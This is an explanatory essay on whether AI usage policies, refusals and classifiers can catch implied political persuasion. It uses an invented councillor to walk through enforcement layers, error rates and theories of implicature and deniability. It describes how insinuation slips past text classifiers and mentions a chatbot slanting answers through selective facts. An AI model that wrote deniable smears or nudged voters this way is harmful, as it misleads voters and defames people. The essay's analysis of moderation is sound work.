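# Can usage policies and classifiers catch political persuasion that is implied rather than stated?

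## How an AI company's political rule is applied to a piece of text

Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, publish usage policies that set out what people may do with the models. The policies restrict some political uses, including spreading falsehoods about candidates, running fake accounts and, at OpenAI, producing campaign messages in bulk. To enforce the rules, the companies train their models to decline certain requests and use classifiers, programs that label or score a text, to check for violations. This works best on messages that state what they mean, but political messages often suggest a claim, take it for granted or put it in a code that only some listeners know, using sentences that are harmless if read literally. Whether rules and classifiers can deal with such messages is partly a question about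 language and partly about error rates.

Suppose a local politician, Councillor Vale, is standing for re-election. One message reads "Councillor Vale takes bribes". Another reads "Vale's brother won three city contracts this year. Funny how that works", and the brother did win the contracts. Most readers will take much the same accusation from both messages, but only the first states it. In the second, the accusation is an implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something a speaker conveys without stating it.

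Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits generating or spreading "false or misleading information" about candidates. The bribery message is the easier case because it makes a definite claim that a reviewer can check. It breaks the rule if Vale takes no bribes, but the words alone don't show whether that is so. The reviewer has to look for evidence, or treat an unsupported accusation of crime against a named person as suspicious in itself.

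The word "false" does not apply to the contracts message, because the stated fact is true and "Funny how that works" states no fact. "Misleading" might fit better. If the contracts went through open tenders in which Vale had no part, a reader who concludes that Vale is corrupt has formed a false belief. But to apply the word, someone first has to write out the implied content as a plain statement, and several candidates fit: Vale steered the contracts, Vale took money for them, city hall favors insiders, or a reporter ought to look into this. Some of those would be defamatory if untrue, and the last is barely a claim. If Vale did steer the contracts, the message is ordinary criticism of an official. Whether the message breaks the rule therefore depends on facts that no reader, human or machine, can find in its text.

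OpenAI's rule on political campaigning applies whether or not a message is true. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bans using its services for political campaigning. The company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is "direct or implied". A speechwriter may have ChatGPT polish the contracts line for a person to deliver, but a campaign may not have it turn the same line into text messages for 5,000 voters.

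### From the request to the account

A volunteer might ask a chatbot for a short post about the brother's contracts that "lets people draw their own conclusions". The published policy only sets the standard for handling this request, and the other layers of enforcement try to put that standard into practice. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the fullest public account of those layers. The company's Safeguards team writes the policy, works with the staff who train the model, runs classifiers on live traffic and investigates accounts.

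The earliest step is refusal, the model's own decision, learned in training, to decline a request. The model bases it on the request, the conversation so far and any instructions from the business whose app the person is using. These can be much better evidence than the finished post. Someone who wants an insinuation (an implicature the speaker wants understood but does not want to be held to) may well have to tell the model what to insinuate. The request "Hint that Vale is on the take, but keep it deniable" states plainly what the post will leave out. A more careful user who supplies the true facts and asks for a wry tone gives the model little more evidence than the post itself would.

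*An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of this layer. The company gave two of its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that built up an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. Anthropic's example of a harmful request is an attempt to generate election misinformation, and its example of a legitimate one is creating campaign content. The volunteer's request looks like campaign content, so a model could score 100% on such a test and still write the Vale post. It isn't obvious that writing it would be wrong.

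If the model does answer, classifiers may still intervene. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models given special instructions or further training, and several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm. They have to handle trillions of input and output tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A classifier that checks only the output doesn't have access to the volunteer's instructions. When a classifier flags text, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour.

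In the last layer, the company reviews the history of accounts. Four hundred variants of the post about Vale's brother, ordered in an afternoon for accounts with different names, reveal a campaign that a single post would not, and nobody needs to interpret the wording to notice. Anthropic summarises single interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which helps it spot behaviour that looks like a violation "only in aggregate", including automated influence operations. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, employees may also step in when automated review of a complex case falls short of a confidence threshold, or when use forms a potentially abusive pattern.

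Account review can miss one user's pattern of activity when a business builds its own app on a model. The business can attach an identifier for each user to the requests it sends, but Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* makes this optional. Without identifiers, the volunteer's four hundred posts arrive mixed with requests from the app's other users.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", so a blocked user is not necessarily punished. However, the policy also lowers the threshold for acting against an account. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording and finds that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation and may now act if it suspects one, with a warning among the possible responses. This is a sizeable change for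 implied messages, because an insinuation often gives grounds only for suspicion.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually returns a score for each category of harm, and someone has to set the threshold at which a score triggers action. In a sample result that OpenAI publishes for its free moderation tool, a text scores 0.95 for hate and 0.12 for violence, and the tool flags it only for hate. The software described in *OpenAI Moderation*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, rejects a text if OpenAI has flagged it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold. Someone also has to choose what to do about flagged text. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer and intervening with the account. None of the categories in the sample result is political, so a developer with a rule about political candidates would need their own classifier.

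Such a classifier, built to find false accusations against candidates, might have a threshold of 0.5 and give the bribery message a score of 0.9 and the contracts message 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch both, but it would also flag many messages that merely mention a politician's family. An example with 1,000 invented messages whose correct labels are known shows the size of this tradeoff.

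| Type of message | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that state the accusation | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Violations that imply it | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Innocent messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All messages | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts.

- Recall is the share of violating texts that the classifier flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are violations: 60 of 105, or 57%.
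- The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that the classifier flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.59. It reaches 1 only if both are perfect, and a low value of either drags it down.

The classifier's overall recall is 60%, but it catches 96% of accusations that the text states and only 24% of those it implies. It would get an excellent score on a test set made up mostly of stated accusations.

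Suppose the developer now lowers the threshold, and the classifier flags 49 of the stated accusations, 31 of the implied ones and 180 of the innocent messages. Recall on implied accusations rises from 24% to 62%, but the false positive rate rises from 5% to 20%, precision drops to 31% and F1 drops to 0.44. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged text. If human reviewers check it, the 180 false alarms cost wages, whereas automatic blocking would stop 180 people from saying something they were entitled to say. F1 does not help with this decision, because its formula leaves out the 720 innocent messages that still pass.

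Violations are much rarer in real traffic than in the table, which makes the rule harder to apply. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, which found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000. Innocent political talk is far more common. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day. The 0.002% figure counts only violations that the analysis recognised. It would leave out any insinuation classified as ordinary campaign writing, so it can't show how much implied material gets through.

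Appeal figures don't show how often users are wrongly banned. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, for all causes, not just political ones, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans overturned. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but appeals amounted to less than 4% of bans, and nobody knows how many of the users who didn't appeal had a good case. Measuring recall and false positive rates requires tests in which every message has been labelled, and labellers may disagree about implied messages.

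### Who is speaking

Everything so far concerns a user who asks a model for a message. Two other speakers can insinuate things about Vale, and the evidence and the rules differ for each.

A person who posts the contracts message on a social network must follow the network's rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The network has the post, the replies, the poster's history and some idea of the audience, but not the request in which the volunteer explained what the post was for. The AI company has that request but usually can't see where the text went, although Anthropic has investigators who monitor social media and messaging platforms for misuse. This split matters because most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging platforms, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Google both makes models and runs platforms, and in its plans for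 the midterms it pointed to its search and advertising policies against deception, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

The last case is one where the model itself implies the political point. A voter asks what there is to know about Councillor Vale, and the chatbot mentions only the brother's three contracts. The reply is true and the user has broken no rule, so a usage policy is not the right way to address it. Companies use training and testing instead. OpenAI designs ChatGPT not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints" in order to nudge a user. Anthropic scores its models on how impartially they treat prompts from across the political spectrum, and reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Its example of a poor result is a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. The difference in length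 makes that slant visible, but slant would be harder to score if the two answers were equally long and one ended by hinting at doubt.

### What catching an implied message takes

The contracts message can be caught only if a rule covers it. A ban on false statements doesn't, but a ban on misleading information or implied advocacy may. There also has to be enough evidence to recover the meaning, which could come from the volunteer's instructions, the other four hundred posts, or public knowledge of Vale and the city's tenders. Some system then has to interpret that evidence correctly. Having the evidence and interpreting it are easy to confuse, but they fail for different reasons. A better model may detect a sneer that an older one classified as small talk, but no model can determine from twelve words whether the tenders were fair.

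Finally, the errors have to be ones that people can accept. A local reporter who writes that Vale's brother won three city contracts this year, and means only that, has written most of the same sentence as someone who wants to imply more.

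## Implicature and presupposition: how a message conveys more than it states

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) is still the standard explanation of how the same sentence can convey an accusation when one author writes it but not when another does. In his opening example, a speaker reports that a friend who has started work at a bank is getting on well, that he likes his colleagues, and that "he hasn't been to prison yet". The last remark states only that the friend has not been to prison, but the speaker uses it to implicate something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who gives in to temptation.

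Grice uses "say" narrowly. What a speaker says is close to the meaning of the words, and context settles only who and what the words refer to, the time, and which sense of an ambiguous word applies. Anything else the speaker conveys must come from something other than the sentence.

Grice's answer is that people treat conversation as a joint activity. They expect each other to contribute whatever its purpose requires at that point, an expectation he calls the cooperative principle. He divides it into four groups of maxims:

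- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Speakers often break these maxims, sometimes openly. A professor who writes a reference for a philosophy job and praises only the student's English and attendance is openly breaking, or "flouting", the maxim of Quantity. The reader can see that something is missing and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. A speaker can also break a maxim without the hearer noticing, which Grice says is liable to mislead.

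Election campaigns aren't very cooperative, but the Vale case only requires readers to assume that the author has a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* does list among the problems for theories like Grice's that speakers often have goals other than cooperation. Grice also admitted that his maxims assume an exchange of information and need widening to cover attempts to influence people.

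### Working out the accusation against Vale

Grice gives a general pattern for deriving an implicature. For "Vale's brother won three city contracts this year. Funny how that works", it goes like this:

1. The author has said that the brother won three contracts from the city this year, and that this is funny, which here must mean odd.
2. The message is about an election in which the brother isn't a candidate. His contracts are irrelevant unless they have something to do with Vale.
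3. Firms win contracts every day. An author who calls this case odd without explaining why has told readers less than they need.
4. Nothing suggests that the author is confused or refusing to explain. The author must therefore have something in mind that makes the contracts both odd and relevant to Vale.
5. The supposition that Vale used a council seat to get the brother the contracts would do both.
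6. The author can expect readers to get this far, and has added nothing to stop them, such as a note that the tenders were open.
7. So the author implicates that Vale steered the contracts.

Grice's version of the last step is satisfied if the speaker intends the hearer to draw the conclusion or is "at least willing to allow" it. A reporter who prints the sentence knowing how readers will take it may therefore be in a similar position to the volunteer.

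The derivation uses a surprising amount of knowledge that is not in the message:

- Vale sits on the city council and is standing for re-election.
- The message is part of the campaign and not business news.
- Councillors can influence who gets city contracts.
- Contracts are worth money.
- People tend to favour their relatives, and officials are not supposed to.
- Three contracts in a year is a lot for one firm.
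- "Funny how that works" is a stock phrase for a coincidence that the speaker doesn't believe in.
- The author and the readers all know these things, and know that the others know them.

A language model will have learned about nepotism, money and the stock phrase in training, but not who Vale is, where the post appeared or how many contracts a firm in this city normally wins. It could still guess what the post implies, often correctly, because "brother" and "city contracts" in one sentence are a strong hint. But the same words in a newsletter for builders might be a joke about a contractor's lucky year.

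Grice also lists features that conversational implicatures should have. Hearers must be able to work them out. Speakers can cancel them, so the author could add "Vale had no say in any of this, I just find the tender rules strange" without self-contradiction. (Whether the author could credibly disown the accusation later without having added this is a separate question.) Implicatures also tend to survive rewording. "Vale's sibling picked up three municipal deals in twelve months. What a coincidence" makes the same accusation in almost entirely different words, so a list of banned phrases will miss many such accusations. The exceptions are implicatures that depend on an odd choice of words, such as a reviewer's remark that a singer "produced a series of sounds" resembling a song.

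Finally, an implicature can be indeterminate. If several suppositions would make sense of a remark, Grice takes the speaker to implicate that one or another of them holds, and the list may be open-ended. His theory therefore predicts the competing readings of the contracts message, from "Vale took money" to "a reporter ought to look into this". The Stanford Encyclopedia counts indeterminacy as another problem for such theories, along with overgeneration, the prediction of implicatures that speakers don't convey. A classifier that followed Grice's method would have both problems, and would sometimes find accusations that nobody had made.

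### Which kinds leave a trace in the words

Political speech contains several kinds of implied content, which differ in how much a reader can find in the text. The best collection of examples is an Italian corpus of 1,500 speeches that 150 politicians gave between 1946 and 2023 (Cominetti, Gregori and colleagues, 2024, *IMPAQTS*). Linguists marked the passages that imply questionable content and wrote out what each one implies.

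The contracts message is what Grice calls a particularized implicature, one that depends on the occasion. Gregori, Paci and Saccone (2026), in *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026*, quote a similar case from the corpus. In 2013 the politician Debora Serracchiani said that a plan by the fishermen's association was sitting, "like many other plans, in the drawers of the Regional Government". They interpret this as implying that the government was not really dealing with the fishermen's problems. The mention of drawers is a clue, but a hearer also has to know who was running the Region. Walter Veltroni, speaking for the opposition, referred to "those polls that were once so often cited and today are so hidden". He didn't say who was hiding the polls or why, but according to Cominetti and colleagues, he implied that the majority knew it had lost support and was deliberately hiding them.

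A generalized implicature is an implied meaning that a form of words carries in most contexts. "Some of the contracts went to open tender" normally conveys that others did not. That reading can be wrong, for instance if the speaker has checked only some of the contracts. Gregori and colleagues give the example of Francesco Storace telling an audience in 2011 that "we do not run away from difficulties", which suggests that somebody else does.

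A conventional implicature is extra content that comes from the meaning of a particular word. Grice's example is "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", where "therefore" conveys that bravery follows from being English. Pino Rauti complained in 1978 that "not even on this matter have we heard any serious statement". The word "even" conveys that one could have expected a statement on this matter.

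Presupposition also tends to show in a sentence's wording. One speaker in the corpus said the State "must stop" being disloyal and hostile to taxpayers, which takes for granted that it is both now. Other common triggers are "again", verbs such as "know" and "regret", and descriptions beginning with "the". Presuppositions typically survive when the sentence becomes a question. Vale can't answer "Has Vale stopped steering contracts to family?" with a plain yes or no without conceding that it happened.

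These categories overlap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats some presuppositions as conventional implicatures. An example from the corpus shows why the labels are hard to apply. A speaker said that Italy did not need another government led by Mario Monti, and then that the last thing it needed was "another government that is a slave to the banks". *They want to pretend not to understand* (Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle, 2025) reports the annotators' explanation, that Monti's government is a slave to the banks, and the corpus labels this an implicature. But the word "another" already presupposes that there has been such a government, and only the identification with Monti depends on the speaker's first statement.

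| Kind | What the words show | What a reader must add |
|---|---|---|
| Particularized implicature | Hints at most | The occasion, the people involved and the author's likely point |
| Generalized implicature | A form of words that usually carries it, such as "some" | Whether anything in this case blocks the usual reading |
| Conventional implicature | A word that carries it, such as "even" or "therefore" | Little beyond what the words refer to |
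| Presupposition | Usually a trigger, such as "stop", "again" or "another" | Whether the content is in dispute |

A text classifier should therefore do much better on presuppositions and conventional implicatures than on particularized implicatures. Cominetti and colleagues noticed that human annotators also agreed more where there was a clear trigger, though they had not yet calculated agreement when they published. In *Teaching LLMs to unveil tendentious implicit contents of Italian political communication* (Paci, Gregori and Panunzi, 2026), models trained on the corpus also did better on presuppositions, fully explaining about three-quarters of them but under a third of implicatures.

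One study seems to suggest that readers need little context to recognize implied content. Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle asked nine linguists how much context readers need to understand 126 sentences, half with implicatures and half with presuppositions. The linguists judged the sentence sufficient on its own in 75% of cases, and in 88% once they could read the four sentences before it. However, they had already seen the implied content and only had to decide whether it followed, which is much easier than finding it. Anyone who has just read "Vale steered the contracts" will see that claim in the contracts message.

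### True statements that mislead

The philosopher Jennifer Saul has written about how lying differs from misleading people with true statements, such as the one about the brother's contracts. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, roughly defines a lie as something the speaker knows to be false and says in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to lead the audience to a false belief. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2012 book, *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, gives her example of Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". If the relationship was over by then, the present-tense sentence was true, though it suggested that there had never been one.

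*The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (Viebahn, 2021) describes a common test, which is whether a speaker accused of lying can consistently reply that they never made the claim. Suppose a doctor knows that a dying woman's son has just been killed. If the doctor tells the woman "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", she can reply that she claimed nothing about today. She can't give that reply if she says "He's fine". The test gives clear results for some standard campaign techniques but not for others.

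Selective omission easily escapes detection. Saul imagines a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling but doesn't mention a shortage of tests. Similarly, an author who reports the brother's contracts but leaves out the open tenders can reply that every word was true. In Grice's terms, the contracts message openly flouts the maxim of Relation, which leads readers to look for an accusation. It also covertly breaks the maxim of Quantity by withholding the fact that would have stopped them. A classifier could detect only the breach of Relation.

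It is harder to say whether a leading question can be a lie. "How many more contracts will Vale steer to family?" presupposes that Vale has already steered some but doesn't assert it, so the question can't be a lie if lying requires saying something false. Yet its author couldn't credibly reply, "I never claimed that Vale steered any, I only asked how many more there would be." Viebahn argues that people can lie by presupposing something, and proposes to define lying by what speakers commit themselves to instead of what they say. On his view, the question could well be a lie. "Did Vale steer the contracts?" doesn't presuppose that Vale steered any, so its author has a much better defence, even if they meant to suggest the same thing.

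Juxtaposition looks the most innocent, as in "Vale joined the procurement committee in January. By June, Vale's brother had three contracts." Saul gives a real example involving Benford's law, a pattern in the digits of certain sets of numbers that analysts sometimes use to check for election fraud. In 2006 an expert wrote that the test was worth taking seriously. In 2020 Joe Biden's precinct totals in key states departed from the first-digit version of the pattern. Both statements were true, and a fact-checker working claim by claim would have passed them, but together they fed the theory that the election was stolen. The same expert then had to explain that the first digits of precinct totals are not useful for diagnosing fraud.

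Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is better than lying. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it is not, except in very special contexts. A traditional defence of the misleader, as the Notre Dame review reports it, is that hearers are partly responsible for conclusions they draw themselves. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty because the victim walked carelessly through a dangerous area. The reviewer finds the analogy unsettling, since a mugging victim need not do anything, whereas a misled hearer has to form the false belief. According to Webber (2023), Clea Rees holds that misleading is generally worse than lying, because it exploits the hearer's trust in what the speaker implies as well as in what the speaker asserts. Webber himself thinks we should generally treat lying as worse. A company doesn't have to settle this to decide whether to treat misleading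 more leniently, because its rule on misleading information is mainly there to prevent false beliefs, and voters can end up with the same false belief whether they are lied to or misled.

### Whether readers check implied content less

The case for policing implied claims would be stronger if people examined them less carefully than stated ones. The linguists Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri, who coordinated the IMPAQTS project, and Viviana Masia are prominent advocates of the view that they do. Gregori and colleagues explain that hearers infer an implicature themselves, so they are less aware that someone has conveyed it to them and less likely to question it. In *ChatGPT for President!*, Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) say that a presupposition presents content as already known, which signals that the hearer needn't process it thoroughly, and that anyone who objects seems uncooperative. Lombardi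 Vallauri has also presented experimental evidence that hearers process presuppositions shallowly.

Garassino and colleagues note that change-of-state verbs such as "stop" and "start" seem to demand more mental effort than simple descriptions, because the hearer has to reconstruct an earlier event. *On the Rhetorical Effectiveness of Implicit Meaning* (2022) also mentions a study by Drai and de Saussure, which found that people remember implied content much as they remember explicit content. It mentions another by Bonalumi and colleagues, which found that people held a speaker to a promise more strongly the more the audience would rely on it, whether the promise was explicit or implied.

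None of this refutes the claim, since people can remember a message and hold someone to it without checking whether it is true. Even the extra effort for "stop" may go into working out what the speaker means. The claim is plausible but unsettled, and it seems more convincing for presuppositions than for a remark like "Funny how that works", which is rather obviously a hint.

### Applying the rule to the spelled-out message

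Hidden content is too common in political language to be treated as suspicious in itself. In the roughly two million words that Cominetti and colleagues had processed, annotators marked 43,776 pieces of questionable implied content, or one for every 47 words. Rallies had the highest rate, with about 41 pieces in an average speech. Parliamentary speeches came next, and press and broadcast statements had the lowest rate, at one for every 57 words. Implicatures and presuppositions were about equally common and together made up most of the total. The rest was vagueness and topicalization, which means slipping a claim into the part of a sentence that only sets the topic.

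The real frequency of implied content must be much higher, because the annotators left out anything that a speaker could fairly expect everyone to accept, such as the existence of the Italian Republic. They may also have marked some implicatures that weren't there, as less expert annotators tended to do, although three people annotated each speech and one of them settled the final version. Even if half of the marks were mistakes, an average rally speech would contain about 20 pieces of questionable implied content.

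Italy is probably not unusual. Cominetti, Cimmino and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative impact of implicit communication*, applied a similar analysis to French and German speeches. Garassino and colleagues found many potentially manipulative presuppositions in political speeches written by ChatGPT. A classifier that flagged any implied content would flag practically every campaign speech, including those written by a company's own model. It would also flag language that is implicit for the sake of brevity or politeness, which Cominetti and colleagues regard as legitimate uses.

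The rule therefore has to apply to the implied content rewritten as a plain statement. The IMPAQTS annotators write such statements, replacing pronouns and words like "here" so that each one makes sense without the speech. Written this way, many of the examples are ordinary politics. "Monti's government is a slave to the banks" and "the State is hostile to taxpayers" are harsh opinions that no sensible rule would forbid. "The majority is hiding polls that show it losing support" is a checkable factual claim. "Vale steered city contracts to a relative" is an accusation of serious misconduct.

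Which implied statement a reviewer should write out also depends on the rule. A reviewer applying a ban on misleading information needs to know what the contracts message accuses Vale of. Under OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages, the reviewer only needs to recover "don't re-elect Vale", which is far easier.

When several statements fit a message, the reviewer needs a way to choose between them. Saul faces a similar problem with incomplete sentences, such as a nurse's "Dave's had enough", which might refer to a particular medicine or to whatever is in the bottle. According to the Notre Dame review, she counts such a sentence as a lie only if the speaker believes every acceptable completion to be false. A reviewer could borrow this standard and find a violation only if every reasonable version of the message breaks the rule. This would allow the contracts message, because in one reasonable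 version it is only a call for someone to look into the tenders. A reviewer who went by the most damaging version would treat it as an accusation of corruption.

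## Deniability: when a speaker can disown what was implied

Deniability is the degree to which a speaker can credibly disown a message that hearers took from the words. If someone accuses the writer of calling Vale corrupt in the contracts message, the writer will naturally point to the mildest reading: "I only said that the brother won three contracts. Somebody should look at how this city runs its tenders." Deniability differs from Grice's cancellability, which requires only that the speaker can reject the implication without self-contradiction. The writer can always add "I don't mean that Vale is corrupt," but readers may not believe it.

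*Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) adapts an example from Grice to show the difference between cancelling an implicature and plausibly denying it. Mary suspects that her husband is having an affair and asks her friend Susy about it. Susy replies that she saw him "with a woman the other day at the cinema". The woman was his sister, whom Susy knows very well. Susy can say without contradiction that she never meant to suggest an affair, so the implicature is cancellable, but Mary is unlikely to accept the denial. Deniability comes in degrees and depends on the situation, whereas an implicature is either cancellable or not.

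A message can suggest an accusation even while disclaiming it. "I'm not saying Vale is corrupt, but three contracts in one year!" cancels the accusation in Grice's sense but still invites readers to conclude that Vale is corrupt. If a rule allowed every message with a disclaimer, campaigns would add disclaimers to their messages.

Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, treats denial as reconstructing the context so that the same words would have meant something else. On this view, a denial is only as plausible as the alternative context it relies on. It would be quite plausible from a blogger who has complained about the city's tenders for years, but weak from a rival campaign's manager who had written the same words. A classifier therefore can't measure deniability from the text alone.

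### Why denials work when everyone knows what the speaker meant

In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp cites Donald Trump's 2016 comment on Russia's annexation of Crimea as an example of insinuation: "This was taken during the administration of Barack Hussein Obama, OK?" The statement is true. Camp thinks the emphasis on Obama's middle name strongly suggests that he held back out of Islamist sympathies. Hearers reach that message through assumptions that Trump never voiced and not everyone shares, so it is hard to prove that he relied on them. He could reply that he was "just saying" when the annexation happened.

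Anyone who challenges an insinuation must first state it, and the speaker can then answer, "You said it, not me". If Vale publicly said, "I did not steer contracts to my brother", voters who had missed the hint would learn of the accusation. A company would run a similar risk if it took down the post and explained that the post accuses Vale of corruption.

Philosophers disagree about why denials protect speakers whom everyone has understood. Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou think deniability concerns what the audience can rationally conclude, and they distinguish it from "untouchability", which concerns what the audience can sensibly do. Andrew Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, argues that the audience can be justifiably confident about what the speaker intended without being in a position to know it. He compares this to a lottery, in which someone with one ticket in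 a million can be almost sure of losing but doesn't know it until the draw. Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, builds on Dinges and Zakkou but argues that social norms can also protect a speaker. Some norms forbid people to retaliate over things they all know, because open acknowledgement would cause a conflict the group wants to contain.

Where Peet's account is right, a company could reduce deniability by gathering more evidence or by acting on evidence that falls short of knowledge. More evidence wouldn't help where Berstler's account is right, because nobody doubts what the speaker meant. But a company is an outsider to most political groups and need not follow their etiquette, although it may still hold back to avoid looking partisan.

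### The strategic speaker

It is odd that speakers hint if hints are inefficient and people usually see through them. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech*, explain this with the example of a driver who has run a red light and is wondering whether to bribe the police officer. The driver, who doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt, can say nothing, offer money openly, or remark that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here". The table uses invented amounts of $50 for the bribe, $200 for the ticket and $5,000 for an arrest.

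| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost if half of officers are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers a bribe openly | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 | $200 | $125 |

If *q* is the share of honest officers, the hint costs 200*q* + 50(1 − *q*) on average and the open offer costs 5,000*q* + 50(1 − *q*). So the hint costs less on average than silence unless every officer is honest, and less than the open offer unless every officer is corrupt.

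This result depends on how the two kinds of officer react to a hint. If both acted on a vague hint half of the time, the corrupt one by taking the money and the honest one by making an arrest, the hint would cost $1,362.50 on average, halfway between silence and an open offer. The driver would do better to say nothing, or to make an open offer if fewer than about 3% of officers were honest, so the hint would never be the best choice. (The cutoff is the ticket minus the bribe, divided by the arrest minus the bribe, or 150 ÷ 4,950.)

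Hinting at a bribe helps a driver only if an honest officer needs a more direct remark to make an arrest than a corrupt officer needs to accept the bribe. Both may understand the hint equally well, but the honest officer has a reason to hold back: innocent drivers make such remarks too, and arresting one could lead to a charge of false arrest. According to Pinker and colleagues, the honest officer's threshold depends on how many innocent and guilty drivers make such remarks, the rewards for good arrests and the penalties for bad ones. A company setting a classifier's threshold has to weigh much the same factors.

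Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, call someone who reasons like the driver a strategic speaker, one who seeks deniability when unsure whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic. The contracts message reaches both kinds of hearer. Sympathetic voters are like the corrupt officer, since they can act on a hunch without risk to themselves. Content reviewers and Vale's lawyers are like the honest officer, because they have to justify what they do. The driver might meet an honest officer, but a public post reaches both audiences at once, so its author has even more reason to hint.

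The payoff table doesn't explain why people hint when the meaning is obvious to everyone. Pinker and colleagues suggest that people treat a stated message as certain and an implied one as at least slightly uncertain, so deniability doesn't have to be plausible, "only possible". They add that speakers act as if an eavesdropper were listening. Unlike a stated offer, a hint can lose its meaning when someone repeats it without the original tone of voice and surrounding conversation. A reviewer who sees one reported post without its thread and a classifier that scores one message at a time are both in the eavesdropper's position. Without that context, a denial may be quite plausible even if no voter in Vale's district would believe it.

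A hint may also lead each reader to suspect Vale without being sure that the others do. When the accusation is open, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and Vale has to respond.

### How far people hold speakers to what they imply

The theory predicts that people who imply something false should face milder consequences than people who state it. Mazzarella and colleagues tested this with stories in which two speakers make the same mistake. In one story, the participant is a supervisor who asks two colleagues about a projector missing from the conference room. One states that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. The other says only that "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday". The projector turns out to have been misplaced. The participant then chooses which colleague to give a demeaning project, which measures punishment, and which to ask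 about kindergartens, which measures trust. Some participants instead met a colleague who presupposed that someone had removed the projector ("It was Louis who removed the projector"). Another group compared a confident colleague with an unsure one.

| Speakers compared | Participants | Would trust the first speaker | Would punish the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied it / stated it | 41 | 73% | 37% |
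| Implied it / stated it (repeat experiment) | 50 | 70% | 50% |
| Implied it / presupposed it | 39 | 77% | 51% |
| Presupposed it / stated it | 43 | 58% | 49% |
| Was unsure / was confident | 37 | 84% | 27% |

Participants clearly preferred to trust the speaker who had implied the falsehood, but they were not significantly less likely to punish that speaker. Only whether the speaker was confident or unsure affected both trust and punishment. Presupposing the falsehood did not protect the speaker. In a further experiment with 151 people and a wider range of trigger words, participants split evenly between the speaker who presupposed the falsehood and the one who stated it. By this measure, readers should lose about as much trust in someone who writes "How many more contracts will Vale steer to family?" as in someone who makes the accusation plainly, at least once they learn that it is false.

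The percentages for implied messages exclude most of the participants who read those messages. Mazzarella and colleagues asked these participants whether the speaker had meant that someone had moved the projector (or the equivalent in other stories), and analysed only those who said yes. In the first experiment, 130 of 210 (about 62%) said no or didn't know, even though the researchers had written the stories to convey that message. They answered after learning that the message was false, which may have made them more charitable. With everyone included, 83% trusted the speaker who implied the falsehood over the one who stated it, and only 26% chose to punish the speaker who implied it. Hinting seems to protect speakers in two ways, since many hearers don't attribute the message to them and those who do are more forgiving.

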